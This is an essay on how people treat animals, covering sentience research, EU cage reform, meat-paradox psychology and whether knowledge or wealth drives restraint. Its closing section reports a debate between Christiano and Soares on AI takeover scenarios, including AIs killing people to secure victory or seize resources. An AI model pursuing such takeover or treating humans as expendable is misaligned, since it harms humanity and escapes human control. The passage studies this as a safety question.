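People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for meat, according to FAO figures. The European Institute for Animal Law & Policy puts the number of chickens at around 70 billion, including at least six billion in the EU. The world total for chickens has grown more than tenfold since 1961, when it was about 6.6 billion, while the human population has not quite tripled.

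Governments record fish by weight, so researchers have to estimate how many there are. A tonne could be 50,000 anchovies weighing 20 grams each or 20 tuna weighing 50 kilograms each. Alison Mood and colleagues divided the recorded tonnage of each species by its typical weight and estimated that farms killed between 78 and 171 billion fish in 2019, and that fishing boats caught 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild fish a year between 2000 and 2019.

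The Sentience Institute, an American research group, estimated in 2019 that about three-quarters of the world's farmed land animals, and about 99% of those in the United States, live in intensive systems. "Intensive" has no agreed definition, so these shares depend on the definition used.

### What scientists learned about animal feeling

According to an article in The Conversation, scientists in the 1970s and earlier commonly dismissed animal suffering as sentimentalism. The European Commission's *Fitness Check of the EU Animal Welfare legislation* (2022) cites a speaker at a 1961 symposium who complained that farm people often assumed animals felt far less pain than humans would.

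Researchers changed this partly by letting animals choose. Danbury and colleagues (2000) tested whether lame chickens are in pain. Fast-growing birds often limp, but a limp could come from a mechanical fault that doesn't hurt. The researchers taught lame and healthy birds from commercial flocks to tell apart two feeds of different colours, one containing the painkiller carprofen, and then offered both at once.

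Lame birds ate more of the feed containing the painkiller carprofen than healthy birds did, and the most severely lame birds chose the highest proportion of it. Better taste wouldn't explain this difference, because the healthy birds should have liked the feed just as much. Lame birds also walked better the more of the drug they ate. The evidence isn't conclusive, because carprofen reduces swelling as well as pain, and Siegel and colleagues did not find the same preference in a 2011 experiment. But pain is the simplest explanation for both the lame birds' preference for the drug and their improved walking.

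Two declarations summed up research of this kind. *The Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness* (Low, 2012), written on behalf of a group of neuroscientists, said that all mammals and birds, and some other animals such as octopuses, have the brain structures and chemistry that generate consciousness. *The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (2024), which more than 200 scientists signed, found strong support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all vertebrates, including fish, and in many invertebrates, including octopuses, crabs and insects. According to Scientific American, the signatories added that it is irresponsible to ignore such a possibility in decisions that affect the animal.

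Some researchers think the New York declaration overstates the evidence. Both declarations record expert opinion and contain no new experiments. Neither could have caused Europe's best-known welfare reform, which took full effect six months before the Cambridge meeting.

### Europe's ban on barren cages

Farmers first adopted battery cages for laying hens because they were cleaner and reduced the spread of disease, according to Food Safety News (2012). Each cage originally held one bird, but later cages held several, with little or no room to walk or stretch. Duncan, a scientist and long-standing critic of the cages, told the outlet that their worst feature was the lack of a nest. A hen starts looking for a nest about an hour before she lays and becomes distressed if she can't find one.

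By 1996, 93% of the EU's laying hens lived in battery cages. *Competitiveness of the EU egg industry* (Van Horne, 2012), a study the egg trade paid for, reports how much space per hen earns a producer the most. The table compares that amount with others.

| Space per hen | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 300–400 cm² | Highest income for the producer |
| 450–500 cm² | Most common allowance in the EU in 1996 |
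| 550 cm² | EU minimum in barren cages from 2003 |
| 624 cm² | A sheet of A4 paper |
| 750 cm² | EU minimum in "enriched" cages |

The European Commission's review found that hens with less than 550 cm² of space each have trouble turning round and standing, and that studies have linked such crowding to more deaths. A farmer can still earn the most by crowding hens this way, because the extra birds more than make up for the losses.

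In 1999 the EU banned barren cages for hens on all but the smallest farms, starting in January 2012. Producers could switch to enriched cages, which have a nest, a perch and some litter, or stop using cages. The Commission says the welfare laws of this period were meant to prevent suffering beyond what was necessary to keep production viable.

A minister told the House of Commons in December 2011 that British producers had spent about £400 million on the change, or £25 per hen (Parallel Parliament, 2011). That works out at 16 million hens. If the new housing lasts 15 years and each hen place yields 300 eggs a year, £25 per hen is just over half a penny per egg, before interest.

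Van Horne estimated that enriched cages raised egg production costs by 7% across the EU. Eggs then cost about 84 euro cents a kilogram to produce, so the increase was less than half a cent per egg. The Commission's review puts the increase at 6% to 14.8%, and the total cost at about €530 million a year if every producer had needed to make the change.

Some member states did not comply on time. The same British minister said that 13 of the 27 expected to miss the deadline, which could leave about 50 million hens in illegal cages.

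The share of EU hens kept in cages of any kind fell to 48% by 2020 and to 34.5%, or 135 million birds, by 2025, according to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026). But the law required only better cages. The Commission says it is unclear whether the ban caused the move out of cages altogether or whether the market would have caused it anyway.

It is also unclear how much better off a hen is in an enriched cage. Barns and free-range farms let hens behave more naturally but expose them to more parasites and infections. For years, hens died at a higher rate in cage-free barns than in cages. A comparison across several countries found that the gap had closed as farmers gained experience, so practical knowledge helped these hens once farmers had decided to keep them in barns.

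The ban may also have moved some of the harm abroad. Van Horne found no animal welfare legislation in Argentina, India or Ukraine. Hens there had 300 to 400 cm² each, and eggs cost roughly 20% to 30% less to produce than in the EU. Tariffs kept most of those eggs out. With tariffs half as high, egg powder from all three countries, and from the United States, would have been cheaper than European powder.

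### Octopuses, crabs and the British law of 2022

Scientific evidence changed the text of Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act. The original bill covered only vertebrates. In 2021 the philosopher Jonathan Birch and colleagues reviewed more than 300 studies for the government and concluded that octopuses, crabs and their relatives are sentient, meaning they can have feelings such as pain and pleasure. The government then added them to the bill. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026) cites the act as an example of the precautionary principle, which favours protecting animals whose sentience is uncertain.

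The act created a committee that can report on whether ministers have properly considered animals' welfare when making policy. Ministers must reply, but they don't have to change the policy. When the government added crabs and lobsters, it told fishermen and restaurants that they would not be directly affected. Britain also had no octopus farms. This shows that evidence can persuade a government to recognise an animal's feelings when doing so requires almost no change in practice. In December 2025, the government said that boiling crabs and lobsters alive was not an acceptable way to kill them and promised guidance, which is a harder test of whether evidence can change how animals are treated.

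### EU reform in 2026

In 2018 campaigners began a petition called End the Cage Age, which nearly 1.4 million Europeans signed. The European Commission promised in 2021 to propose a ban on cages by the end of 2023, but missed the deadline. The petition's organisers sued, and on 25 November 2026 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had failed in its duty by not publishing a new timetable, according to Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after "historic victory"* (2026).

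The EU court's ruling on cage-free reform did not order a ban. The European Commission needs a timetable only while it still intends to act, so the ruling might even discourage it from making clear promises in future. The organisers' spokesperson called the ruling a historic victory, but *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026), from the European Institute for Animal Law & Policy, is more cautious and more accurate.

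The Commission does say it intends to act. Fitto, Hansen and Várhelyi (2026), in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Fitto, Commissioner Hansen and Commissioner Várhelyi*, announced in July that it would publish proposals on laying hens and meat chickens by the end of the year, and one on pigs in 2027. It has still not set a date for rabbits, calves, ducks, geese or quail. FarmingUK expects the first proposals on 9 December and describes a leaked draft that would give existing egg farms 12 years to stop using cages. If the law takes effect in 2028, the last cages could remain until 2040, 19 years after the original promise.

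The same draft would end the routine killing of male chicks, which lay no eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat. EU hatcheries kill about 330 million a year. Hatcheries can now use machines to identify the sex of embryos inside the egg and remove the males before they hatch. The Commission estimates that ending the killing would cost about 0.1 euro cents per egg, and the whole reform about 0.3 cents.

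Research does feed into these plans. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches public consultation on revision of on-farm animal welfare rules* reports that they will draw on advice from the European Food Safety Authority, the EU's scientific adviser on food and farm animals. In 2023 the authority advised keeping no more than 11 kilograms of meat chicken per square metre, or about four full-grown birds. EU law allows up to 42 kilograms, or nearly 17 birds. A law can lag this far behind scientific advice when following it would be expensive.

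### The meat paradox

Most people say they care about animals, but most also eat them, a conflict psychologists call the meat paradox. People can escape the discomfort by giving up meat, but it is easier to decide that the animal doesn't feel very much.

In one experiment from *Don't Mind Meat?* (2012), Bastian and colleagues showed meat-eaters pictures of a cow and a sheep. They described one animal as moving to another field to graze, and the other as going to an abattoir and then to supermarkets as meat. Participants rated each animal's mental capacities, and gave lower ratings to the one that was going to become food.

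The participants rated a cow or sheep as having less of a mind after learning only what people were going to do with it. The effect was modest, but Jacobs and colleagues found it again in 2024 with a much larger sample. Another experiment in the original paper helps rule out other explanations, such as the abattoir story making the animal seem more like an object. Everyone in that experiment wrote about how meat is produced, but those who expected to eat meat straight afterwards rated the animals' minds lower than those who expected to eat fruit.

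In these experiments, the way people used an animal partly determined what they believed about it. The hope that knowledge leads to kindness assumes the reverse, that people first form a belief about an animal and then decide how to treat it. The results suggest that people will resist evidence about pigs more than evidence about parrots. But the experiments measured short-term changes in ratings, so they don't show that people can ignore strong evidence forever.

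People also seem to support bans on products they still buy. While the EU was discussing the ban on barren cages, a British survey found that 79% of consumers supported it. On average, they said they would pay 43p (about 31%) more per dozen eggs, far more than the change cost, though people often say they would pay more than they really do. But buying cage-free eggs changes the lives of very few hens, so it can make sense for people to care more about supporting a ban as voters, which helps to change the lives of millions.

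### Slow reform, or better production?

A hopeful reading of this history is that knowledge does bring reform, but slowly. In 1964 the campaigner Ruth Harrison described factory farming to British readers in *Animal Machines*. The next year, a government committee recommended that every farm animal should have room to turn round, groom itself and stretch its limbs. Barren cages were banned 47 years later. On this view, reform will speed up as alternatives become cheaper, just as egg-sexing machines have made it affordable to stop killing chicks. Cheap substitutes for meat could spare many more animals.

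A less hopeful reading is that people have mainly used their knowledge of animals to produce more from them. Once scientists had discovered vitamin D, farmers could keep chickens indoors all year. Genetics had an even larger effect. Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised three strains of chicken on the same feed: two that breeders had stopped selecting for growth in 1957 and 1978, and a commercial strain from 2005. At eight weeks the birds weighed an average of 0.9, 1.8 and 4.2 kilograms. Rapid growth strains their hearts and legs, which is why so many were lame enough to be used in the painkiller experiment. *What does the 'Livestock' Strategy really mean for animals?*, from the European Institute for Animal Law & Policy, reports that the Commission's 2026 livestock strategy still praises new breeding techniques as a "win-win" for the economy and the environment, and objects that the animals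 suffer as a result.

Knowledge about raising production spreads more easily than knowledge about welfare because it is profitable. A farmer who learns how to make chickens grow faster can earn more from the next flock, while one who learns that hens need nests has to buy the nests and compete with rivals who ignore the research and sell cheaper eggs. Most farms therefore tend to apply welfare research only when a law or a large buyer makes everyone follow it. Production research has so far had a much larger effect, since the number of chickens has grown by tens of billions while Europe's cage reform has reached a few hundred million hens.

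Both readings fit the past fairly well, but they lead to different predictions. If learning about animals' feelings has an effect of its own, treatment should improve after a discovery even when the cost of improving it hasn't changed. Crabs and lobsters could be used to test this, because British law recognises their sentience and the fishing industry would have to pay for gentler methods. Researchers could compare Britain with countries that have similar fisheries but no such law. They could also give randomly chosen shoppers information about animal minds and track what they buy for several years, since what people say they will buy is a poor guide to what they actually buy.

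Cheaper substitutes would test the effect of price. In 2023 the supermarket chain Lidl cut the prices of most of its plant-based products in Germany to match the animal versions, and later reported that their sales had risen by more than 30%, presumably without customers learning anything new about animals. The figure doesn't show whether customers bought less meat, and a shop's own sales report is weak evidence. It would be more revealing to see what people did if meat became cheaper again. Those who had switched only because of the price would switch back. But if eating fewer animals also made people more willing to believe that animals have minds, as the meat-paradox experiments suggest it might, some of them would support a ban and keep to their new diet even when it cost more.

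## Does restraint come from knowledge, or from wealth, values and institutions?

Because knowledge, wealth, security and better government grew together, researchers try to separate their effects by comparing people or countries at a single point in time. Most of these comparisons show only correlations, because establishing causation requires an experiment or a situation that closely resembles one.

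### Intelligence and vegetarian diets

In *IQ in childhood and vegetarianism in adulthood*, Gale, Deary and colleagues (2007) followed 8,170 people born in Britain during one week of April 1970. The participants took intelligence tests at age 10, and at 30 they told interviewers whether they were vegetarian. Only 366 (4.5%) said they were, but a third of those also ate fish or chicken.

The vegetarians had scored about five IQ points higher as children. Each extra 15 points was associated with 38% higher odds of being vegetarian, or 20% higher after the researchers adjusted for sex, social class and qualifications. For someone with a 4.5% chance of being vegetarian, 15 extra points would mean a chance of 6.1%, or 5.4% after the adjustment. Even 30 extra points would mean a chance of only about 8% on the larger estimate, so the great majority of very clever people in this generation still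 ate meat.

The study can't show that intelligence caused the difference, since parents may have influenced both their children's scores and their diets. Adjusting for qualifications may also hide part of a real effect, if clever children go to university and give up meat because of what they learn there. Some people may have given up meat for their health. Wealth probably doesn't explain the difference, because the vegetarians earned about the same as everyone else.

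Evidence about kindness to people is mixed too. *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2025) used Swedish records on 1.2 million people, mostly men who had taken cognitive tests for military service. Men who scored one standard deviation higher were 40% more likely to give to charity. *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving* (Petrova, 2026) reports that comparing 5,786 pairs of male twins cut the estimates by about half, but the link remained, and income did not explain it.

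Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates found the opposite pattern when they asked 1,320 adults about their values. According to GOOD's *A new study found that smarter people tend to care less*, those with higher cognitive ability rated every moral value on the questionnaire, including care for others, as less important. This may only mean that clever people are more reluctant to endorse broad moral statements. The Swedish records are better evidence of conduct, but they don't cover how people treat animals.

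### Beliefs about minds, and whom people help

Psychologists use the word "speciesism" for giving a being less moral weight merely because of its species. In *The Moral Standing of Animals* (2018), Caviola, Everett and Faber measured it with six statements, such as "Morally, animals always count for less than humans." They gave this scale and other questionnaires to 242 Americans.

People with more empathic concern tended to be less speciesist. The correlation was −0.46, which means the two measures shared about 21% of their variation (the square of the correlation). Open-minded thinking had a weaker link with speciesism (−0.17, or about 3%), and education (−0.02) and income (0.10) had no clear relationship with it. Education is only a rough guide to cognitive ability, and a sample this small could miss a weak link, but empathic concern clearly predicted speciesism better than education did.

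In another of their studies, 140 people divided 100 donation points between two charities. They rated chimpanzees as more intelligent than humans with severe mental disabilities, but still gave the humans 72 of the points. Many people would defend that choice. The result suggests that someone can think highly of an animal's mind without giving the animal equal weight.

Reasoning doesn't always help animals either. *Liking but Devaluing Animals* (Caviola and Capraro, 2020) randomly assigned people to rely on either reason or emotion when dividing an imaginary $100 between charities. Those told to rely on emotion gave $55 to humans and $45 to animals, while those told to rely on reason gave $73 to humans and $27 to animals. When the choice was between dogs and pigs, reasoning made the split more even, reducing the dogs' share from $74 to $63.

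Because assignment was random, the instructions probably caused these differences, although the researchers excluded about 15% of participants for failing a check. A brief instruction to use reason is also a weak test of Peter Singer's argument that consistent reasoning widens concern, because nobody challenged the participants to justify their choices.

Children know less than adults, so they offer another comparison. Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Speciesist*, told children and adults in the United States and Spain a story in which magic snow had made some humans and monkeys much cleverer than others. Participants then chose whom to save from sinking boats. Children aged 6 to 10 were less likely than adults to put humans first, even when the human and the monkey were equally clever. This shows that concern for animals can come before much knowledge of them. It doesn't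 show that knowledge makes people less kind, because children learn customs as well as facts while they grow up.

People who work with farm animals may know them well and still worry less about their welfare. *What We Know about the Public's Level of Concern*, a review of surveys in developed countries, reports that rural people knew more about farming than city people but showed less concern for the welfare of farm animals. Many rural people depend on farming for a living, and higher welfare standards would cost them money.

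### Ethics professors and their students

If moral reasoning improves conduct, people who do it professionally should behave better than their colleagues. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects. Sixty percent of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the other professors. But 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their previous evening meal, almost the same as the 38% across all three groups.

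The ethicists held stricter opinions than their colleagues but ate similar dinners. This comparison can't show that studying ethics has no effect, because people choose their own careers and we don't know what the ethicists would have eaten if they had chosen another field. The result also varies by country. Among 417 professors in German-speaking countries, ethicists were more likely than others to be vegetarian, although they behaved no better on most other matters.

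A classroom experiment gives stronger evidence about cause. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020), 1,332 students at the University of California, Riverside, spent a week studying the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. They read an article, could watch a video, and discussed the topic for 50 minutes. The researchers then collected 13,642 campus food receipts from 495 of the students.

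Before the class, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat in both groups. Afterwards, the share fell to 45% among students who had studied the ethics of eating meat and stayed at 52% among the others. In the first group, 43% agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% in the second. The three researchers had disagreed in advance about the outcome, and Schwitzgebel had expected no detectable change in what students bought. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior* reports no sign that meat purchases rose again during the two months of monitoring.

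Students were not assigned to classes entirely at random. In the spring, the researchers opened places in paired classes gradually to spread students almost at random, but they could not do this in the autumn. Vegetarian teaching assistants led all the meat discussions, and the students may have responded to them as much as to the argument. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, a later study by Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, again found a fall in meat buying, from 51% to 42% of the larger purchases. Half of those students also saw footage of factory farms, which made no detectable difference to their opinions.

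Plain facts can also change what students eat. In a trial described in the Vegan Society's *Research briefing*, Andrew Jalil and colleagues randomly chose some undergraduate classes to hear a 50-minute lecture on how food affects the climate and people's health. They analysed 49,301 meal purchases and found that the lecture reduced the chance of buying a meat meal by nearly 5 percentage points. This is good evidence that information can cause restraint, although the students may have been thinking only of their health and the climate, not of animals.

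People also eat less meat when giving it up becomes easier. Garnett and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of increasing vegetarian availability on meal selection and sales in cafeterias*, changed the menu at a Cambridge college without trying to persuade anyone. When two of the four main dishes were vegetarian instead of one, vegetarian meals' share of sales rose by about 8 percentage points. The California students' meat purchases fell by about as much after a week of studying philosophy.

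### Does harm fall once people are rich enough?

Economists have proposed that environmental damage first rises with income and then falls, a pattern they call the environmental Kuznets curve. Poor countries build factories and clear land, and richer ones can afford cleaner technology and stricter laws. A simple version is

H = aY − bY²

where *H* is yearly harm, *Y* is income per person, and *a* and *b* are positive numbers that researchers estimate from data. Harm peaks when income reaches a/(2b). If *Y* is in thousands of dollars, *a* is 2 and *b* is 0.05, harm is 15 units at an income of $10,000, peaks at 20 units at $20,000, and is back to 15 at $30,000.

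Grossman and Krueger (1995), in *Economic Growth and the Environment*, found curves of this kind for many air and water pollutants. A river can recover once factories stop polluting it, but a species that has died out doesn't return when environmental damage declines.

The evidence for wildlife is also weaker. *Economic growth, biodiversity loss and conservation effort* (Dietz and Adger, 2003) found no such curve for species loss in tropical countries, although richer governments did make more effort to conserve. *Environmental Kuznets Curve* (McPherson and Nieswiadomy, 2005) did find one for threatened birds and mammals. *Evaluating the Relative Environmental Impact of Countries* (Bradshaw, Giam and Sodhi, 2010) combined measures such as forest loss, fishing and threatened species, and found no fall in damage at high incomes. A country's total wealth was the best predictor of its total damage.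 National figures also understate the damage done by rich countries that import food from cleared land abroad.

Programmes that give money to poor families test the effect of extra income more directly. *The Ecological Footprint of Poverty Alleviation* (Alix-Garcia et al., 2013) compared Mexican communities just above and just below the poverty threshold for a cash programme. The money increased deforestation, apparently because families bought more beef and milk, which take a lot of land to produce. But *Conditional cash transfers to alleviate poverty also reduced deforestation in Indonesia* (Ferraro and Simorangkir, 2020) found that a similar programme reduced forest loss in villages there by about 30%. One likely reason is that families with cash no longer had to clear land after a bad harvest.

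Extra money can therefore make people more or less restrained, depending on how they use it. Paying them specifically for restraint has a more predictable effect. In *Cash for carbon* (2017), Jayachandran and colleagues randomly chose 60 of 121 Ugandan villages and offered forest owners there about $28 a year for each hectare they left standing. Over two years, tree cover fell by 4% in those villages and by 9% in the others. Owners could accept the money whether or not they cared about the chimpanzees living in the forests.

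### Governments and large wild animals

Protection also depends on whether a government can enforce its own rules. *Successful conservation of global waterbird populations depends on effective governance* (Amano, Székely and colleagues, 2018) analysed counts of 461 waterbird species at 25,769 sites. It compared the trends with possible causes, including economic growth, protected areas and the quality of government, assessed by measures such as political stability, violence and regulation.

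Governance was the factor most closely linked to changes in the birds' numbers. According to Pacific Standard's *How Political Instability Undermines Protected Areas*, numbers generally rose in well-governed regions such as Europe and North America, and fell in South America and in western and central Asia. They fell most steeply in the regions where the economy was growing fastest. Protected areas helped only where governance was good. In the University of Cambridge's *Political instability and weak governance lead to loss of species, study finds*, Tatsuya Amano suggests this is partly because unstable governments can't stop illegal hunting, even inside reserves.

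The study can't prove that better government saves birds. Well-governed countries also tend to be rich, and many had drained their wetlands long before the counts began, so their remaining birds had less habitat left to lose. Waterbirds also migrate, so hunting in one country can lower the counts in another. But reserves failed in badly governed countries, which is hard to explain if knowing which places to protect is enough.

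War is an extreme failure of government. *Warfare and wildlife declines in Africa's protected areas* (Daskin and Pringle, 2018) followed 253 populations of large plant-eating mammals between 1946 and 2010. The frequency of armed conflict in an area predicted their decline better than any other factor tested. During wars, soldiers and hungry civilians shoot animals for food, and rangers leave or stop receiving their pay.

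Poor countries can still do a great deal for wildlife. Lindsey and colleagues (2017), in *Relative efforts of countries to conserve world's megafauna*, scored 152 countries on three measures of how they treat large land mammals:

- how much of the country these animals still occupy
- how much of that range is inside protected areas
- how much the country spends on conservation at home or abroad, relative to the size of its economy

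Botswana, Namibia and Tanzania ranked highest, and the United States ranked nineteenth. About 70% of African countries scored above average, while about a quarter of countries in Europe and Asia scored well below it.

The index measures spending as a share of a country's economy, so a poor country can get as much credit for spending as a rich one that spends far more. It also favours countries that still have lions and elephants, which puts Europe at a disadvantage because it lost most of its largest animals long ago. Some African governments earn money from wildlife tourism, and colonial rulers created several of the famous parks by evicting people. A high score is therefore evidence of restraint but not necessarily of kindness. It does show that a country needn't become rich before it protects animals that eat crops and sometimes kill people.

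### Changing attitudes to wildlife

Wealth could still make people kinder over time by changing what they value. Manfredo and colleagues (2020) tested this idea in *The changing sociocultural context of wildlife conservation*, using a survey of 43,949 Americans in all 50 states. They distinguished people with "domination" values, who think wildlife exists mainly for humans to use and manage, from people with "mutualism" values, who see wild animals as part of their own community and deserving of care.

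States with higher incomes, more education and larger urban populations had more people with mutualist values. These states also had fewer hunters and less support for killing wolves that cause trouble. In the western states, where Manfredo's team had run a similar survey in 2004, mutualists had since become more common and people with strong domination values less common.

Manfredo and colleagues attribute the shift to modernisation. People who live in cities rarely hunt for food or lose livestock to predators, and they mostly know animals as pets or from films, so they find it easier to think of a wolf as something like a person. This fits the evidence, but income, education and city life rise together in their data, so we can't tell from the survey how much each contributes. City people are also not necessarily better informed about wolves than ranchers.

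Colorado's vote on wolves in 2020 showed how much it matters who bears the cost. Voters ordered the state to bring wolves back, by 50.9% to 49.1%. Much of the support came from cities such as Denver and Boulder, east of the Rocky Mountains, but the law required the state to release the wolves west of the mountains, where most counties had voted against it. Urban voters may have cared sincerely about wolves, but they were also unlikely to lose a calf to one. (The state compensates ranchers for livestock that wolves kill.)

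### Security and surplus

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell offer a broader theory in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They argue that humans evolved a moral outlook that adapts to what they learn early in life about the dangers around them, rather than a fixed tendency to exclude outsiders. Where strangers bring disease, violence or competition for food, restricting concern to one's own group is advantageous. Where people are safe and have more than they need to survive and raise children, they can extend concern to strangers and animals, a wider morality that Buchanan and Powell call a luxury good.

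Knowledge still matters in the theory, but mostly indirectly. Medicine reduces disease and better farming produces a surplus, which makes people safe enough to reason about whether their moral rules are consistent. Buchanan and Powell also think progress can reverse if conditions worsen or if politicians falsely convince people that outsiders threaten them.

Some evidence about people fits this. The University of Bath's *Childhood disadvantage can limit the social benefits of intelligence later in life* describes a study in which cognitive ability strongly predicted trust in others in high-income countries, but much less so in poorer ones. Childhood hardship also weakened the link. In a dangerous place, an intelligent person may correctly conclude that trusting strangers is unwise.

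A threat can quickly change how people treat animals. In *The Great Cat and Dog Massacre* (2017), the historian Hilda Kean describes how Londoners had about 400,000 pets killed in the first week of the Second World War in 1939, before any bombs fell. Many owners did this out of concern for their pets, because they thought a painless death was kinder than leaving them to face bombing and hunger.

Factory farming is the most serious problem for the theory as an account of how people treat animals. It spread fastest in unusually safe and rich countries, where people had plenty to eat and could most easily have afforded to do without it. Security may be necessary for wide concern, but it is clearly not sufficient. Buchanan and Powell's conditions also remove only some of the reasons for excluding others. Hens pose no threat to people, for example, but people still cage them because it makes eggs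 cheaper.

### Where the moral circle has narrowed

In *The Narrowing Circle*, the essayist Gwern Branwen doubts that moral concern has widened overall. The essay, which *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* cites against simple stories of progress, argues that historians count the beings people have begun to care about and ignore those they have stopped caring about. For most of history, people gave great moral weight to gods, spirits and dead ancestors, whom they fed, kept promises to and sometimes died for. Today, people in many countries do little of this and describe the change as an advance in knowledge, so the circle of moral concern can never appear to shrink.

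One reply is that spirits don't exist, so nobody suffers when people stop leaving them food. Learning this made people's concern more accurate without making them less kind. The reply applies less well to the dead, whose wishes were once real, and even less well to animals that benefited from beliefs about the sacred.

In southern Madagascar, Tandroy and Mahafaly people traditionally consider it taboo to eat the radiated tortoise, but people from outside the region who don't share this taboo have hunted the tortoises heavily. Someone who gives up the taboo because its supernatural basis is false has learned something true, but the tortoise has lost the protection the taboo gave it. Whether the person finds another reason to spare the tortoise depends on what else they value.

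Branwen's argument shows that better knowledge can remove reasons for restraint as well as add them. It doesn't show that the moral circle has shrunk on balance, because there is no agreed way to weigh the neglect of ancestors against the protection of whales.

### Comparing the candidate causes

The table rates how well the evidence supports each factor as a cause of restraint towards animals. A strong rating doesn't mean that the factor has a large effect or makes people kind.

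| Candidate cause | Best evidence for | Best evidence against | Strength of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | A randomised lecture cut students' meat purchases by nearly 5 points, and research on eggshells led to the DDT ban | Whaling governments ignored their scientists, and rural people know more about farming but worry less about farm animals | Moderate: a real but small effect on diet, and larger effects only when someone with power acts |
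| Moral argument | Meat purchases fell from 52% to 45% in the class experiment by Schwitzgebel and colleagues | Schwitzgebel and Rust found that ethicists ate meat about as often as other professors | Moderate for small changes over a few months, weak for lasting ones |
| Wealth | Richer American states have more mutualists, and cash payments reduced forest clearing in Indonesia | Cash payments increased clearing in Mexico, and total damage rises with national wealth | Weak: the effect goes both ways |
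| Security | Armed conflict was the best predictor of wildlife decline in African reserves | Factory farming spread fastest in safe, rich countries | Moderate for wild animals, weak for farmed ones |
| Governance | Amano and colleagues found that protected areas helped waterbirds only in well-governed countries | Well-governed countries also run intensive farms and import goods from cleared land | Fairly strong for enforcing protection, weak for creating the wish to protect |
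| Low cost of restraint | Payments roughly halved tree loss in a randomised trial in Uganda, and extra vegetarian dishes raised their share of sales | Protecting the vaquita would cost the public little, yet gillnets remain | Strong, although it explains restraint better than kindness |

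## If AI cared for people as much as people care for wild species, would people survive?

People spare animals most reliably when it requires little sacrifice. One hopeful argument about AI relies on the same fact. An AI that controlled far more than the Earth could keep humanity alive with a negligible share of its resources, so it might do so even if it cared about people only very slightly.

### Christiano's argument

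Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this argument in 2023 in online exchanges with Nate Soares about AIs that had already taken over. He said people care a little about what other creatures want, even creatures too weak to resist. People kill cows only to get something else, and they wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain. He thought humanity would collectively give well over a millionth of its resources to protecting the preferences of any weak agents that existed.

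Soares uses "pseudokindness" to mean that an agent devotes some small share of its resources to satisfying the preferences of existing weak agents. He wanted a new word because "kindness" suggests much more.

Christiano understood Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky to be about 90% confident that an AI would give less than a trillionth of its resources to this, and perhaps nothing. He found that confidence surprising because humans, the one example of a highly intelligent mind, give at least a million times as much. Soares granted that even a trillionth might give people now alive an enjoyable future if the AI used it in precisely the right way.

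Christiano thought an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. In the discussion below Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, he says three other causes are more likely than complete indifference. AIs at war with each other might grab resources from people to win. A fairly weak AI might kill people because it couldn't otherwise be sure of defeating them. Or an AI might have a goal incompatible with human survival, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre.

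### What share of income goes to wild species?

Christiano offered the millionth as a safe guess, which we can roughly check against spending on conservation. In October 2026, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated that biodiversity finance came to $74.9-92.4 billion a year between 2023 and 2025 (Eco News, *Biodiversity finance reached USD 74.9-92.4 billion annually between 2023 and 2025*, 2026). About two-thirds of this is governments' spending at home. Another $16.1 billion a year is public aid to other countries, less than the $20 billion that rich countries had promised to help raise by 2025, and $12.9 billion is private.

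For world income, ELD Initiative's *State of Finance for Nature 2026* equates $571 billion with 0.5% of global output in 2024, which implies a total of about $114 trillion. The division is then:

$74.9 billion ÷ $114 trillion = 0.066%

$92.4 billion ÷ $114 trillion = 0.081%

People therefore spend 7 or 8 cents of every $100 on biodiversity, or 660 to 810 millionths of their income. The true figure is probably higher, because the estimate of domestic spending covers only 104 countries with 61% of world output, according to *OECD*, a summary in Ukrainian (Lytvynova, 2026). If the remaining countries spent at the same rate, the total would be $104 billion to $133 billion, or about a tenth of 1% of income.

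Much of this money is meant to help people. The OECD's *Mobilising finance for biodiversity* describes protecting nature as an investment in economic resilience as well as an environmental necessity, because farms and cities depend on pollination, clean water and flood control. According to The Nature Conservancy's *Biodiversity Finance Trends 2025*, about 90% of the biodiversity aid that governments give directly to other countries also counts towards climate goals.

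Nobody records how much of the spending is for the animals' own sake, so any estimate of that share involves guesswork. One strict method assumes that the 90% applies to all biodiversity spending and counts only the remaining 10%. A stricter one counts only international giving by private philanthropies, which the UK government's *Biodiversity Finance Trends Dashboard 2025 (accessible version)* (2025) puts at $0.6 billion in the latest year.

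The last column of the table compares each amount with subsidies that harm nature. It uses the Paulson Institute's estimate of $840 billion a year, up from $500 billion in its earlier report, according to slides from Development Asia (2025).

| What counts as spending for other species' sake | Amount per year | Millionths of world income | Harmful subsidies for each dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| All biodiversity spending | $74.9–92.4 billion | 660–810 | $9–11 |
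| One-tenth of it | $7.5–9.2 billion | 66–81 | $91–112 |
| International private philanthropy only | $0.6 billion | 5 | $1,400 |

The second row is probably too low, since a government can protect a forest for both its carbon and its monkeys. The third leaves out what people give to wildlife in their own countries, though it may include some gifts made partly for human benefit. Even so, the third row is five times Christiano's millionth. His claim about humans holds up well if conservation spending is a fair measure of what he meant.

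Conservation may not be a fair measure, because he was talking about respecting what weak agents want, while conservation mostly aims to keep species in existence. Those aims often conflict. A ranger who shoots goats to save a rare plant is harming animals that have preferences for the sake of a species that has none.

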